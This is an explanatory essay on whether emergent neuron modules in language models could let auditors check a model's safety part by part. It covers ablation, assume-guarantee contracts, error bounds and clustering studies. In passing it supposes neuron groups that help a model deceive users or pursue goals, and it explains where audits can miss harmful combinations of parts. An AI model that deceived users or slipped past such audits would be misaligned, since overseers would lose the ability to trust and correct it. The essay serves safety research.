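# Whether emergent modules in language models could support safety audits done part by part

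## The proposal to audit a language model in parts

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Developers write the training procedure, which sets the model's billions of numerical weights. Nobody writes the resulting program, so an auditor judging whether a model is safe to deploy has no design document to check it against.

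An auditor can test a language model on only a tiny share of its possible inputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. Auditors can also examine the model's internals, but the same survey describes fine-grained analysis of the largest models as requiring a lot of computation and sometimes intractable.

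When a system is too large to check whole, software engineers' standard approach is to divide it, check each part against its own specification, and reason from the parts to the whole. A compositional audit would do the same for a language model. Proponents hope this could work because trained models reportedly contain groups of neurons with recognisable functions. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found largely separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the neurons of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, into groups with labels such as "Algorithmic Programming". Such groups are candidates for emergent modules, which are groups of components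 in a trained network that appear to carry out one function though no designer put them there.

The whole approach also faces a long-standing doubt. The essay *complex systems are hard to control* accepts that engineering practices such as modularity and redundancy are useful, but it classes deep networks as complex adaptive systems, which raise control problems that standard engineering methods do not address. Which view is right depends on how these models work internally.

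### How a transformer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the input into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position a head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the correspondingly weighted mix of values to the stream. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. For a stream vector $h$ it computes

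$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Each of the numbers that come out of $\sigma$ is the activation of one MLP neuron.

If one leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum of the initial vector and everything that the components have added since:

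$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right).$$

The sum makes a model easier to take apart, because it separates each component's contribution from the others. It also causes much of the difficulty, because every contribution stays in the stream. As Li and Subramani (2026) note in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, any component can therefore influence any later one, even one many layers later. A transformer component receives the whole stream, unlike a function in a well-written program, which receives a short list of named arguments.

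The number of parts depends on what counts as a part. Each of the five main models that Li and Subramani studied, all small by current standards, has between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

### Features, circuits and ablation

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks do not naturally decompose into the built-in pieces that an auditor might check one by one. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are patterns in a model's activations that track a concept and affect how that concept shows up in the model's behaviour. A feature is often a direction in the space of possible activation vectors.

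The leading explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. Two neurons can hold three features if the three directions lie 120 degrees apart. In coordinates the directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), so the first neuron takes part in all three features and the second in two. The features interfere with each other, since activating one also produces a reading of −0.5 on each of the others. With thousands of neurons, the directions can be nearly perpendicular and the interference much smaller. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, partly because neurons with several meanings can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. For an audit, the sharing matters more than its cause. If one neuron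 serves functions in two different modules, any division that assigns each neuron to a single module will leave it out of at least one module where it belongs.

A circuit is a subgraph of a model's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. In the best-known example, two attention heads in different layers together continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers test whether a proposed circuit is necessary, meaning the behaviour disappears when they remove it, and sufficient, meaning the behaviour still occurs when only the circuit is active.

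Both tests depend on ablation, which replaces a component's activation to see what changes. A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so the experimenter must write something in its place. The usual choices are these:

- Zero ablation writes zeros.
- Mean ablation writes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs.
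- Resample ablation writes the output that the component produced on another input, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation writes the output from a matched input with a different correct answer. Han and colleagues, for instance, pair 86 + 15 with 86 + 16.
- Optimal ablation, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes, starts from the mean and adjusts it to the constant that does the least damage.

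Zero ablation can do harm unrelated to the component's job. Later components have learned to work with a residual stream within a certain range, and *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component may push the stream outside that range. Mean ablation is less disruptive because it keeps the component's average output in the stream.

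The choice of replacement values matters most for the result an auditor would most like to have, that a part can do its job on its own. *Through the Looking Glass* found that removing the components its method selected gave similar results under zero, mean and resample ablation, to within seven percentage points. When the test was reversed, keeping those components and replacing everything else, the model's prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros but 3 percent with resampled values. Zeros made the circuit look more capable because they also removed components that had been pushing against the prediction. A claim that a part works on its own therefore means little unless we know what replaced the rest of the model.

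Two measures recur in this literature. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions, typically a model's output before and after an ablation:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.8 and "is" 0.2, and an ablation moves both to 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If nothing had changed, it would be zero. The average divergence over many inputs can stay close to zero even when the output changes completely on a few of them, which is a problem if those few are the ones the auditor cares about.

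The Jaccard index compares two sets by dividing the number of members they share by the total number of distinct members across both. Two groups of 100 neurons with 50 in common score 50/150, or 0.33, even though half of each group is shared. Two random selections of a tenth of a model's neurons would score about 0.05 by chance.

### Modules by design and modules by training

In software, a module exists because a programmer drew a boundary and decided what may cross it. Some AI systems have modules in this sense, for example when engineers join several networks trained for different purposes. An emergent module is not designed this way, so someone has to find it in the finished model, usually with an algorithm. Most clustering algorithms return groups whether or not the network has any real divisions, so it is safer to call each group a post-hoc cluster, which may or may not be a module.

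Modularity has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A network is structurally modular when its components form groups with dense connections inside them and sparse connections between them, and functionally modular when different groups do different jobs. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether structural modularity leads to functional modularity. They built small recurrent networks from two modules of 25 neurons each and gave each module an image of a different handwritten digit. To solve the task, each module had to recognise its own digit and, ideally, learn one bit about the other, namely whether the two digits had the same parity (both odd or both even).

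Béna and Goodman then varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules that were active. A standard score for structural modularity, $Q$, equals $(1-p)/[2(1+p)]$ in this design and cannot exceed 0.5. Even when $Q$ was above 0.4, with fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections active, the modules showed only weak specialisation by all three of the measures used. Specialisation rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum. These are toy networks, and the result doesn't show how often the same thing happens in transformers. But it does mean that an auditor who finds a densely connected cluster cannot conclude from the wiring that the cluster has its own function.

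Béna and Goodman take their idea of a functional module partly from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Two of the properties they list bear directly on auditing. Separate modifiability means that damage to one module does not affect how another works. Information encapsulation means that a module has only restricted access to information outside its own state. A part with both properties would be close to what a software tester expects.

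### Ngo's proposal and module pruning

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made an early case in 2021 for thinking about the safety of large networks in terms of emergent modules. He started from neuroscience, which has linked skills such as language use and memory consolidation to particular brain regions, often well before anyone could explain how those regions work. Perhaps researchers could map a neural network in the same way. His definition of emergent modularity requires that a network's weights give rise to a modular structure and that the modules correspond to particular functions. The modules may be large, like the human visual system, or small and specific.

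He says this is weaker than Fodor's notion, because the sets of neurons need not contain encapsulated information. Early clustering work suggested that some small networks have structural modules, but he says the evidence is mixed on whether these modules match internal functions.

Ngo's main proposed safety use was removing unwanted modules. If researchers could find the modules responsible for goal-directed agency or deception, they could set the weights in them to zero, which he called module pruning. This would presumably damage useful abilities too, so he suggested training the model further in the hope that it would regain them without fully recreating the unwanted module. For instance, a developer might zero out the neurons most responsible for offensive content learned from internet text, then continue training on a smaller, more trustworthy dataset. Ngo also raised the possibility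 of training agents to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehaviour would be concentrated in a module that developers could remove. He described these ideas as speculative.

The analogy with brains is weak because nearby neurons in a brain can communicate faster and with less energy than distant ones, which favours local modules, while a standard artificial layer has no such geometry. Han and colleagues partly answer this objection. They report specialisation in models whose training does not penalise the number of active neurons, so specialisation does not seem to require pressure to save energy.

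Pruning also requires less of a module than an audit does. It can succeed if most of the unwanted behaviour comes from the group that developers remove and the rest of the model recovers. An audit must account for every effect that the group and the rest of the model can have on each other. Without encapsulation, a group that behaves well in isolation may behave differently when other parts send it information that the test left out. Retraining after pruning also changes the weights, so an auditor would have to repeat any earlier checks.

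### Whether modules must have clean interfaces

The post *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* suggests that the missing boundaries should appear on their own. Its example is a customer who can supply resources and an artist who can make sculptures. To trade, the customer must send a message that picks out one sculpture from all the possible ones, and the artist must interpret the same message the same way every time. When there are too many possible sculptures to number, the message has to describe the sculpture piece by piece (how many figures, what expression on each). The code for each piece has to stay fixed, so the two parties end up with a data format.

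The post applies this reasoning to any two specialised modules inside a network. If they work together, they need a channel and a consistent message format. A researcher who decoded the format could read every message on the channel and edit messages with fewer side effects than changes to arbitrary weights tend to have. According to the post, such channels should exist between, for example, a network's model of the world and its planning process. This would be close to ideal for an auditor, who could discover the interface between two parts, meaning the full set of routes by which one can affect the other, and then monitor it.

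The proposal assumes that specialised modules exist. A commenter who had spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, the MySQL database's storage engine, doubted that they necessarily do. His example was a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and runs inside almost every query. After twenty years of optimisation it probably works correctly, but it has no clear internal boundaries, because the easiest fix is usually to reuse whatever variable is at hand. He suspected that a neural network would likewise connect a neuron to any other that supplies useful information, unless its architecture prevents the connection.

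Another commenter was not persuaded, because even 1,500 lines are a small part of the whole codebase, the programmers' own notes divide the function into five phases, and a typical condition in it uses perhaps four to eight of those hundreds of variables. The commenter considered the code modular in a broader sense, but conceded that nobody yet has a good definition of that sense.

Even if both are right, the auditor would still have a problem. Dividing a function into five phases that share hundreds of variables helps someone understand it, but a tester still cannot certify phase three alone, since any earlier phase might have changed a variable that phase three uses. The components of a transformer are in much the same position because they share the residual stream. Training them all together makes this harder, because a network can gain efficiency by mixing functions, for instance by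 building preferences into how it categorises the world.

So the existence of specialised groups, which the newer studies make fairly plausible, does not settle whether an auditor can use them. That depends on three further questions:

- Are the clusters crisp? Their boundaries must be clear, with few components belonging to several groups or to none, or the auditor cannot say what each check covered.
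- Are they stable? They should come out the same when the data, the method's settings or the model version change within reason. Otherwise a certificate for one set of parts says little about the parts that the next analysis finds.
- Are they causally isolated? A part should affect the rest of the model only through its stated interface. Any other influence is leakage, and leakage can make the combined conclusion false even when every separate check was sound.

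## What a safety argument built from parts requires

Software engineers combine separate checks using assume-guarantee reasoning. They give each part a contract stating what the part may assume about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) uses the notation $\langle \alpha\rangle\, C\,\langle\gamma\rangle$ for a contract in which component $C$ guarantees $\gamma$ as long as $\alpha$ holds.

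The simplest rule joins a component $M_1$ to a component $M_2$ that receives its output:

$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\, M_1\,\langle G\rangle \qquad \langle G\rangle\, M_2\,\langle P\rangle}{\langle A\rangle\; M_1 \parallel M_2\;\langle P\rangle}$$

If both contracts above the line hold, so does the contract below it, under which the combined system guarantees $P$ whenever $A$ holds. To prove this, take any run of the combined system in which $A$ holds. By the contract of $M_1$, $G$ holds in that run. $M_2$ assumes $G$, so by its contract $P$ holds too.

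The method is designed so that the engineer never has to examine the combined system. Two components with 1,000 possible states each can have 1,000,000 states together, but checking them separately involves only 2,000.

Dardik and Kang's running example is a simplified version of two-phase commit, a protocol that makes several machines agree on whether to commit or abort a database transaction. Each machine runs a resource manager, which reports when it has prepared its share of the work. Until then, it may abort on its own. A transaction manager collects the reports and sends the order to commit or abort. The safety property $P$ is that no resource manager commits while another aborts.

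One way to split the proof is to let $G$ be the claim that the transaction manager orders a commit only after every resource manager has prepared, and never orders both a commit and an abort. An engineer can prove $G$ from the transaction manager's code alone, then check the resource managers without looking at that code. By $G$, if one resource manager commits, all of them have prepared and no order to abort will arrive. A prepared manager can no longer abort on its own, so $P$ holds. The assumption $A$ is the simplified protocol's assumption that the network is perfect.

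This works because the two components share no variables. Dardik and Kang define the combination of components only for that case, and their components affect each other only through named actions such as "prepare" and "commit". Leakage would occur if, for example, a maintenance script could overwrite a resource manager's status directly. Both proofs would still be correct, but the machines could disagree.

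The method scales well where interfaces are explicit. Dardik and Kang also used it, with some manual help, on an industrial protocol from the database company MongoDB that no existing automatic method of this kind could handle. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) proves a similar result for program modules, which engineers can verify by different techniques as long as each module conforms to a safety interface at its boundary.

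### Contracts around a neural network

Engineers can put a contract around a neural network too. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, describe an emergency braking system in which a network labels camera images and the braking software acts on the labels. The safety property is that when a traffic light is red, the vehicle's speed reaches zero within three seconds. They split it into two contracts:

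- For the brakes and the vehicle: if the label is "red", the speed reaches zero within three seconds.
- For the network: if the image shows a red light, the label is "red".

The contract for the brakes is ordinary engineering, but the network's is much harder to write because nobody can define the set of all images of a red light, and a tiny change to an image may flip the label. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore prove something narrower. They group labelled training images into clusters, each with a centre $c$ and a radius $r$, and use a solver to prove that the network gives the same label to every possible input within distance $r$ of $c$. The regions where the proof succeeds make up the network's contract. They had already tried this on networks with 300 hidden units each, from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved 177 regions safe, though in 52 of them they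 ruled out only particular wrong labels.

The argument gives no assurance for inputs outside the proven regions, so the vehicle also needs a run-time guard that detects these inputs and takes a fail-safe action. Păsăreanu and colleagues add that finding suitable assumptions is typically difficult manual work, and that testing a component instead of proving its properties gives only empirical guarantees.

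The network in this example is a single part with a boundary that engineers designed, taking in an image and producing a label. Newer work keeps the contract in the same place. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives a specification of the network from the system's safety property, then uses a specialised solver for the network and a theorem prover for everything around it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that applying formal verification directly to large general-purpose models raises severe problems of scale and specification. They would put contracts at explicit interfaces outside the model, but they caution that such a contract records what engineers expect of a learned component and does not by itself guarantee that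 behaviour.

A compositional audit based on emergent modules would move the contracts inside the network, where no engineer has drawn a boundary.

### Contracts inside a transformer

The resource managers' assumption was about one other component. A transformer component reads the residual stream, so its assumption is about the sum of all earlier writes. An auditor therefore has to show that the guarantees of all the earlier components together imply that assumption.

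Suppose a part works correctly only if unrelated writes along the direction it reads add up to no more than 1. With 100 earlier parts, the simplest solution is to limit each one's writes along that direction to 0.01. All 100 specifications now contain a clause that exists only to protect another part, and each further part that reads the stream adds more such clauses.

Modules that span several layers cause another difficulty because they can depend on each other in a circle. Single components never do, since information flows only from earlier layers to later ones during one pass through the model. But if a language module has neurons in layers 3 and 9, and a reasoning module has neurons in layers 5 and 12, each feeds the other. The simple rule doesn't apply here. If each module's contract requires it to behave well only when the other does, both could misbehave from the start without breaking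 their contracts. Sound rules exist for such cases, as Păsăreanu and colleagues explain, but they need an inductive argument. Here the induction would go layer by layer, and the auditor would have to write contracts for the slice of each module in each layer, which would remove much of the benefit of having a few large modules.

Someone also has to write the specifications. An auditor can watch a part and describe what it does, but an accurate description is not a safety requirement. A group of neurons that reliably helped a model deceive its users would still match an accurate description of its behaviour. The auditor also needs an argument that the described behaviours, taken together, rule out the harm in question.

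Even the descriptions are often incomplete. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) considers how to test a published circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit completes sentences in which one of two names appears twice and the right answer is the other name. A full test would require knowing how the model combines the outputs of several attention heads that do the same job, and whether the signal that suppresses the repeated name encodes the name itself, its position or both. The published account of the circuit settled neither point, so the paper only sketches the test.

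### How small errors add up

Suppose an auditor describes a model as a chain of stages, and the description of stage $i$ is wrong by at most $e_i$ on any given input. Errors from earlier stages also pass through stage $i$, which can magnify them by a factor of at most $L_i$. If $E_i$ is the total error after stage $i$, then $E_i \le L_iE_{i-1}+e_i$. Applying this repeatedly from $E_0=0$ gives

$$E_n \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n} L_j .$$

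Suppose each of ten stages introduces an error of 0.01. If no stage magnifies errors ($L=1$), the total error is at most 0.10. If every stage can double them ($L=2$), the bound is 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512), or 10.23. If every stage halves them ($L=1/2$), the bound is just under 0.02. An auditor who measured only the error of each stage could not tell which of these bounds applies.

In a transformer, each block adds its output to its input, so $L$ can exceed 1 even when the block's own output is not very sensitive. A block whose output changes by a tenth of any change in its input can have an $L$ of 1.1. Over 32 such blocks, an error of 0.01 per block gives a total error bound of about 2.0, compared with 0.32 for $L=1$. These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel, but an auditor who assumes they do would need measurements to support that and would no longer have a proof.

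Parts may also meet their contracts on most inputs and break them on a few. If 100 parts each break their contract on 0.1 percent of inputs, the share of inputs on which at least one part fails is at most the sum, 10 percent (the union bound). The share would be about 9.5 percent if the failures were independent, and only 0.1 percent if all the parts failed on the same inputs. To lower the bound for the whole model to 0.1 percent, the auditor would have to show that each part fails on no more than 0.001 percent of inputs. Showing that by random testing, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 300,000 inputs per part without a single failure.

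These sums include only violations of contracts that somebody has written. Harm can also come from combinations of parts that no contract covers, and 100 parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

### Parts that are harmless only when apart

Suppose two parts each write 0.6 along the same direction in the residual stream, and a later neuron fires and triggers a harmful output only when the total exceeds 1. Either part alone leaves the neuron inactive, but together they reach 1.2. An auditor who tests each part with the other switched off will miss the harmful output.

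*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal example with two capabilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and a rule that anyone who has both can reach a forbidden outcome $f$. Two agents with one capability each are safe separately but unsafe together. Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks for AI systems that use several tools, and found that 42.6 percent contained a step that needs several capabilities at once. That figure is weak evidence about how common joint hazards are among neurons, because it concerns tools outside the model and a step with several requirements is rarely a hazard. Spera, who has a provisional patent on the paper's methods, acknowledges that the basic effect was already known in logic and computer security. For example, *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) studies processors that save time by guessing what a program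 will do next. It shows that some programs are secure under each guessing mechanism alone but insecure when the mechanisms operate together.

This failure is consistent with the proved assume-guarantee rule, which requires guarantees that together imply the safety property. "Harmless on its own" is not such a guarantee. If the contracts had limited each part to 0.5 along the dangerous direction, the total could never exceed 1 and the pair would be safe. Spera's claim that better component design cannot repair the failure is therefore too strong, though it holds for audits that only check whether each part can do the forbidden thing by itself. But to set the 0.5 limit, an auditor must already know that the later neuron exists and what it does, and nobody has a list of the harmful combinations of parts in a trained network.

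Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, likewise argue that agents proven safe separately can be unsafe as a group. They also prove a more general limit for agents that can run arbitrary programs. An agent might run some program $p$ and then, if $p$ finishes, run a dangerous program $q$. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether $p$ finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every program. This obstacle comes from the agent's tools. A single pass through a transformer is a bounded computation, so the result does not rule out an audit of the network's parts, but it limits what such an audit could conclude about an agent that writes and runs its own code.

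### Palumbo and colleagues' four tests

Researchers who explain a network's internals seldom state contracts, but Palumbo and colleagues offer something close. They treat an explanation as a program whose steps correspond one to one with stages of the model. A translation $\alpha_i$ turns the model's activations after stage $i$ into values that the program uses, and a translation $\gamma_i$ goes the other way. They then propose four axioms, each of which must hold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on inputs from a chosen distribution:

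- Prefix equivalence: running the program from the start through step $i$ gives the same value as running the model through stage $i$ and translating the result.
- Component equivalence: step $i$ alone, given the translated input of the model's stage $i$, gives that stage's translated output.
- Prefix replaceability: if the program replaces everything up to stage $i$ and the model finishes the computation, the final answer stays the same.
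- Component replaceability: the final answer also stays the same if the program replaces stage $i$ only.

Component equivalence comes closest to checking a part against its contract. The prefix axioms test whether the parts still work after the analyst joins them.

Their main case is a small two-layer transformer that they trained on 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_0$ or not $x_2$", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model was right on 99.76 percent of test formulas.

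They found a three-stage algorithm inside the model. The first layer parses the text into clauses. Five variables allow only 32 assignments, and 34 of the second layer's 512 MLP neurons respond to particular ones. The output stage then acts as a logical "or", answering "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough. Each value of $\varepsilon$ below is the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval.

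| Axiom | Parser | Evaluating neurons | Output stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.0128 |
| Component equivalence | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.00433 |
| Prefix replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Component replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.00433 |

The parser's 0.0000374 means the test found no mismatches on 80,000 formulas, and it is the lowest value a test of that size can give. The program gets the evaluating neurons' state wrong on up to 18 percent of formulas, yet replacing the neurons with the program changes the final answer on only about 1 percent. Palumbo and colleagues also tried a simpler account of the same neurons. It was wrong about their state on 31 percent of formulas but changed the answer on only 0.3 percent, so an auditor who looked only at final answers would have preferred it to the more accurate program.

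Results about individual components don't imply results about a prefix, meaning the first $i$ steps joined together. If each step is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon_0$, the union bound shows that the prefix is wrong with probability at most $i\varepsilon_0$. This bound gives no information once $i$ reaches $1/\varepsilon_0$. Replaceability has no such bound without strong extra assumptions, such as that every stage of the model is invertible.

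The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Adding the three component-equivalence figures gives about 0.19, while the measured end-to-end figure is 0.0128, because the output stage discards most of the earlier errors. Component figures can also be too optimistic. When Palumbo and colleagues had the program's parser replace 1 percent of clauses with random ones, the component figures for the two later stages did not change, but the end-to-end figure rose to 0.0315. An auditor therefore needs to test the assembled program as well as its steps, which offsets some of the work saved by auditing part by part.

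Even these tests can miss an error when two parts do the same job in parallel and the analyst has misdescribed both. Replacing one part with its faulty description changes nothing, because the other still supplies the correct result. To catch the error, the auditor would have to replace parts in combination. Palumbo and colleagues give a preliminary axiom for that case but say that nobody can evaluate it efficiently in its current form.

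With these axioms, an auditor could check a complete explanation stage by stage, put a confidence level on each result and see where the explanation goes wrong. The auditor would still have to find the stages first. In the 2-SAT model, the stages followed the network's layers, and the task had an exact definition of a correct answer. Neither is true of a group of neurons for social reasoning, for example.

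### Choosing the right division into parts

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures map onto one another, to study how to divide a model. In this framework, a model has a syntax, which is a diagram of boxes and wires, and a semantics, which is the function each box computes. The notation $[\![\cdot]\!]$ denotes the map from a box to its function.

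A human can explain the model by way of its structure, with a map $I_S$ from boxes to explanations, or by way of its behaviour, with a map $I_C$ from functions to explanations. The central requirement is that the two agree:

$$I_S = I_C \circ [\![\cdot]\!].$$

For example, an analyst might label a box "date parser" because of its position in the diagram, but observe that it responds to any four-digit number. The box's position and behaviour then lead to different explanations, and the interpretation fails.

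Agreement alone is too weak a requirement, since one could truthfully label every box "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that each explanation be detailed enough to reconstruct its box's function to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. They say that reconstructing every component this way necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole, which is true when $\varepsilon$ is zero. With any positive tolerance, errors can grow from box to box, as in the ten-stage calculation, so an auditor would need a separate bound on the total error.

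An auditor would use the framework mainly to compare divisions of the same model. Gauderis and colleagues warn that if the division is wrong, even perfectly described parts will not add up to an explanation of the whole. They prefer the division with the shortest total description, counting the connections between parts, the functions inside them and the effort of explaining those functions in human terms. A few huge parts have simple connections but incomprehensible functions, while millions of tiny parts have the reverse problem. An auditor could use the same measure to check whether a proposed set of modules is any better than the model's ordinary layers. The work is theoretical, though, and the effort of explaining a function depends on the person it is explained to. The framework also allows some parts to go unexplained, which would leave gaps in a safety audit that somebody has to deal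 with separately.

### Measuring whether parts are crisp, stable and causally isolated

An auditor with a set of candidate modules could measure the three properties. A fourth property to measure is coverage, the share of the model's behaviour that the identified parts account for.

| Property | Possible measurement | Formal guarantee | Statistical audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Share of components that belong to exactly one part | Can allow overlaps if the contracts describe them | Can allow some overlap |
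| Stable | Jaccard index between repeated analyses, compared with chance | Not needed for one fixed model; needed to reuse the proof | Needed if parts or labels carry over to new data or versions |
| Causally isolated | Change in a part's output when only things outside its interface change | No unlisted influence, or a proven limit on it | A measured limit on most inputs |
| Coverage | Share of behaviour that remains when the identified parts run without the rest | Complete, with a contract for any remainder | High, with separate tests of the remainder |

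Causal isolation is the property that a formal guarantee can least do without. Let $z$ be the values that pass through a part's stated interface, $r$ the state of everything else in the model, and $m(z,r)$ the part's output. Strict isolation means that $m(z,r)=m(z,r')$ for every $z$, $r$ and $r'$ that can occur. A statistical audit could settle for

$$\Pr\big[\,\lVert m(z,r)-m(z,r')\rVert>\delta\,\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

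with $r'$ taken from other inputs that produce the same, or nearly the same, $z$. The auditor also needs the reverse test, which asks whether the part affects the rest of the model by any route other than its stated outputs.

A leakage figure means little without the width of the interface, for instance the number of directions that the part may read. Declaring the whole residual stream to be the interface gives a perfect score on the input side, because no input can then come from outside the interface, but the contract has to describe the entire stream and the auditor gains nothing.

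A proof about a particular group of neurons in a fixed model stays valid even if another clustering method would have grouped them differently. Stability still matters because developers update their models often, and without stable parts they would have to find the modules, write the contracts and prove them again after each update. In a statistical audit, stability also matters because parts that change with the sample of text may reflect the sample more than the model.

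The tolerances in a statistical audit also depend on where the inputs come from. A part that breaks its contract on 0.1 percent of ordinary requests may be acceptable if requests arrive at random. But a user looking for failures can repeatedly send the requests that cause them.

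## Clusters found without naming tasks in advance

Before an auditor can measure any of these properties, somebody has to find candidate parts. Han and colleagues did this by picking tasks such as arithmetic and looking for the neurons that respond to them. This method only finds functions researchers thought to look for, and auditors also need to find unexpected ones. The alternative is to have an algorithm divide the model into groups first, then work out what each group does. Researchers have tried this using a network's weights, the activity of its neurons, and estimates of how much each neuron affects the output.

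### Early work on image classifiers

Early work of this kind, from 2020 and 2021, mostly used small networks that classify images. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each network as a graph. Every neuron is a node, and an edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers if the network has a connection between them. The edge's weight is the size of that connection, ignoring its sign. They scored a division of the neurons into groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$ by its normalised cut:

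$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the edge weights at each of the group's neurons. Each fraction is therefore the share of a group's connection weight that leads outside it, and dividing n-cut by $k$ gives the average share. Groups with no connections between them would score zero. If neurons were assigned to four groups at random, about 75 percent of the weight would cross a boundary.

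Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally infeasible, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which gives an approximate answer. This method assigns each neuron coordinates using the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, then groups neurons with similar coordinates.

A network can score low just because it has a few large weights and many small ones. To check this, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered each shuffled version in the same way. If the trained network scores lower than all its shuffled versions, the arrangement of its weights must matter too.

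The table below gives results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, after pruning removed 90 percent of their connections. The CIFAR-10 rows come from an earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which later work by the same group superseded. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step. The middle columns show n-cut divided by the number of clusters, which is four.

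| Training images | Dropout | Weight crossing boundaries | After shuffling | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | No | 50% | 51% | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST (digits) | Yes | 46% | 51% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | No | 47% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Yes | 43% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | No | 52% | 50% | 1 of 10 |
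| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Yes | 46% | 50% | 9 of 10 |

Most of these networks are only slightly more clustered than would be expected by chance. Even in the best case, 43 percent of a cluster's connection weight leads out of it. The 2020 paper describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". An auditor who used these clusters as modules would have to treat nearly half of all the connection weight as part of the interfaces between them.

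The algorithm returns groups even in untrained networks with random weights. In those networks, 58 to 61 percent of the weight crossed the boundaries between the groups it found, well below the 75 percent expected from random groups. The comparison with shuffled weights is therefore necessary.

Even if a network is more clustered than its shuffled versions, its clusters may not have recognisable functions. In one experiment in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, networks memorised random labels for 3,000 images of noise. All ten networks trained without dropout were more clustered than their shuffled versions, and about as clustered as the networks trained on images of clothing. Networks that could not learn their random labels mostly showed no such effect. Clustering therefore seems to come with learning, even when there is nothing meaningful to learn.

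Filan and colleagues found similar patterns in some larger networks. Six models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. But the results depended on the settings. When they looked for two clusters instead of four or more, none of the small networks they tested was significantly clustered. With one common training method, the n-cut was sometimes near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, so they discarded those networks and trained new ones. All of this work concerned image classifiers, and Filan and colleagues left open whether the results extend to other domains.

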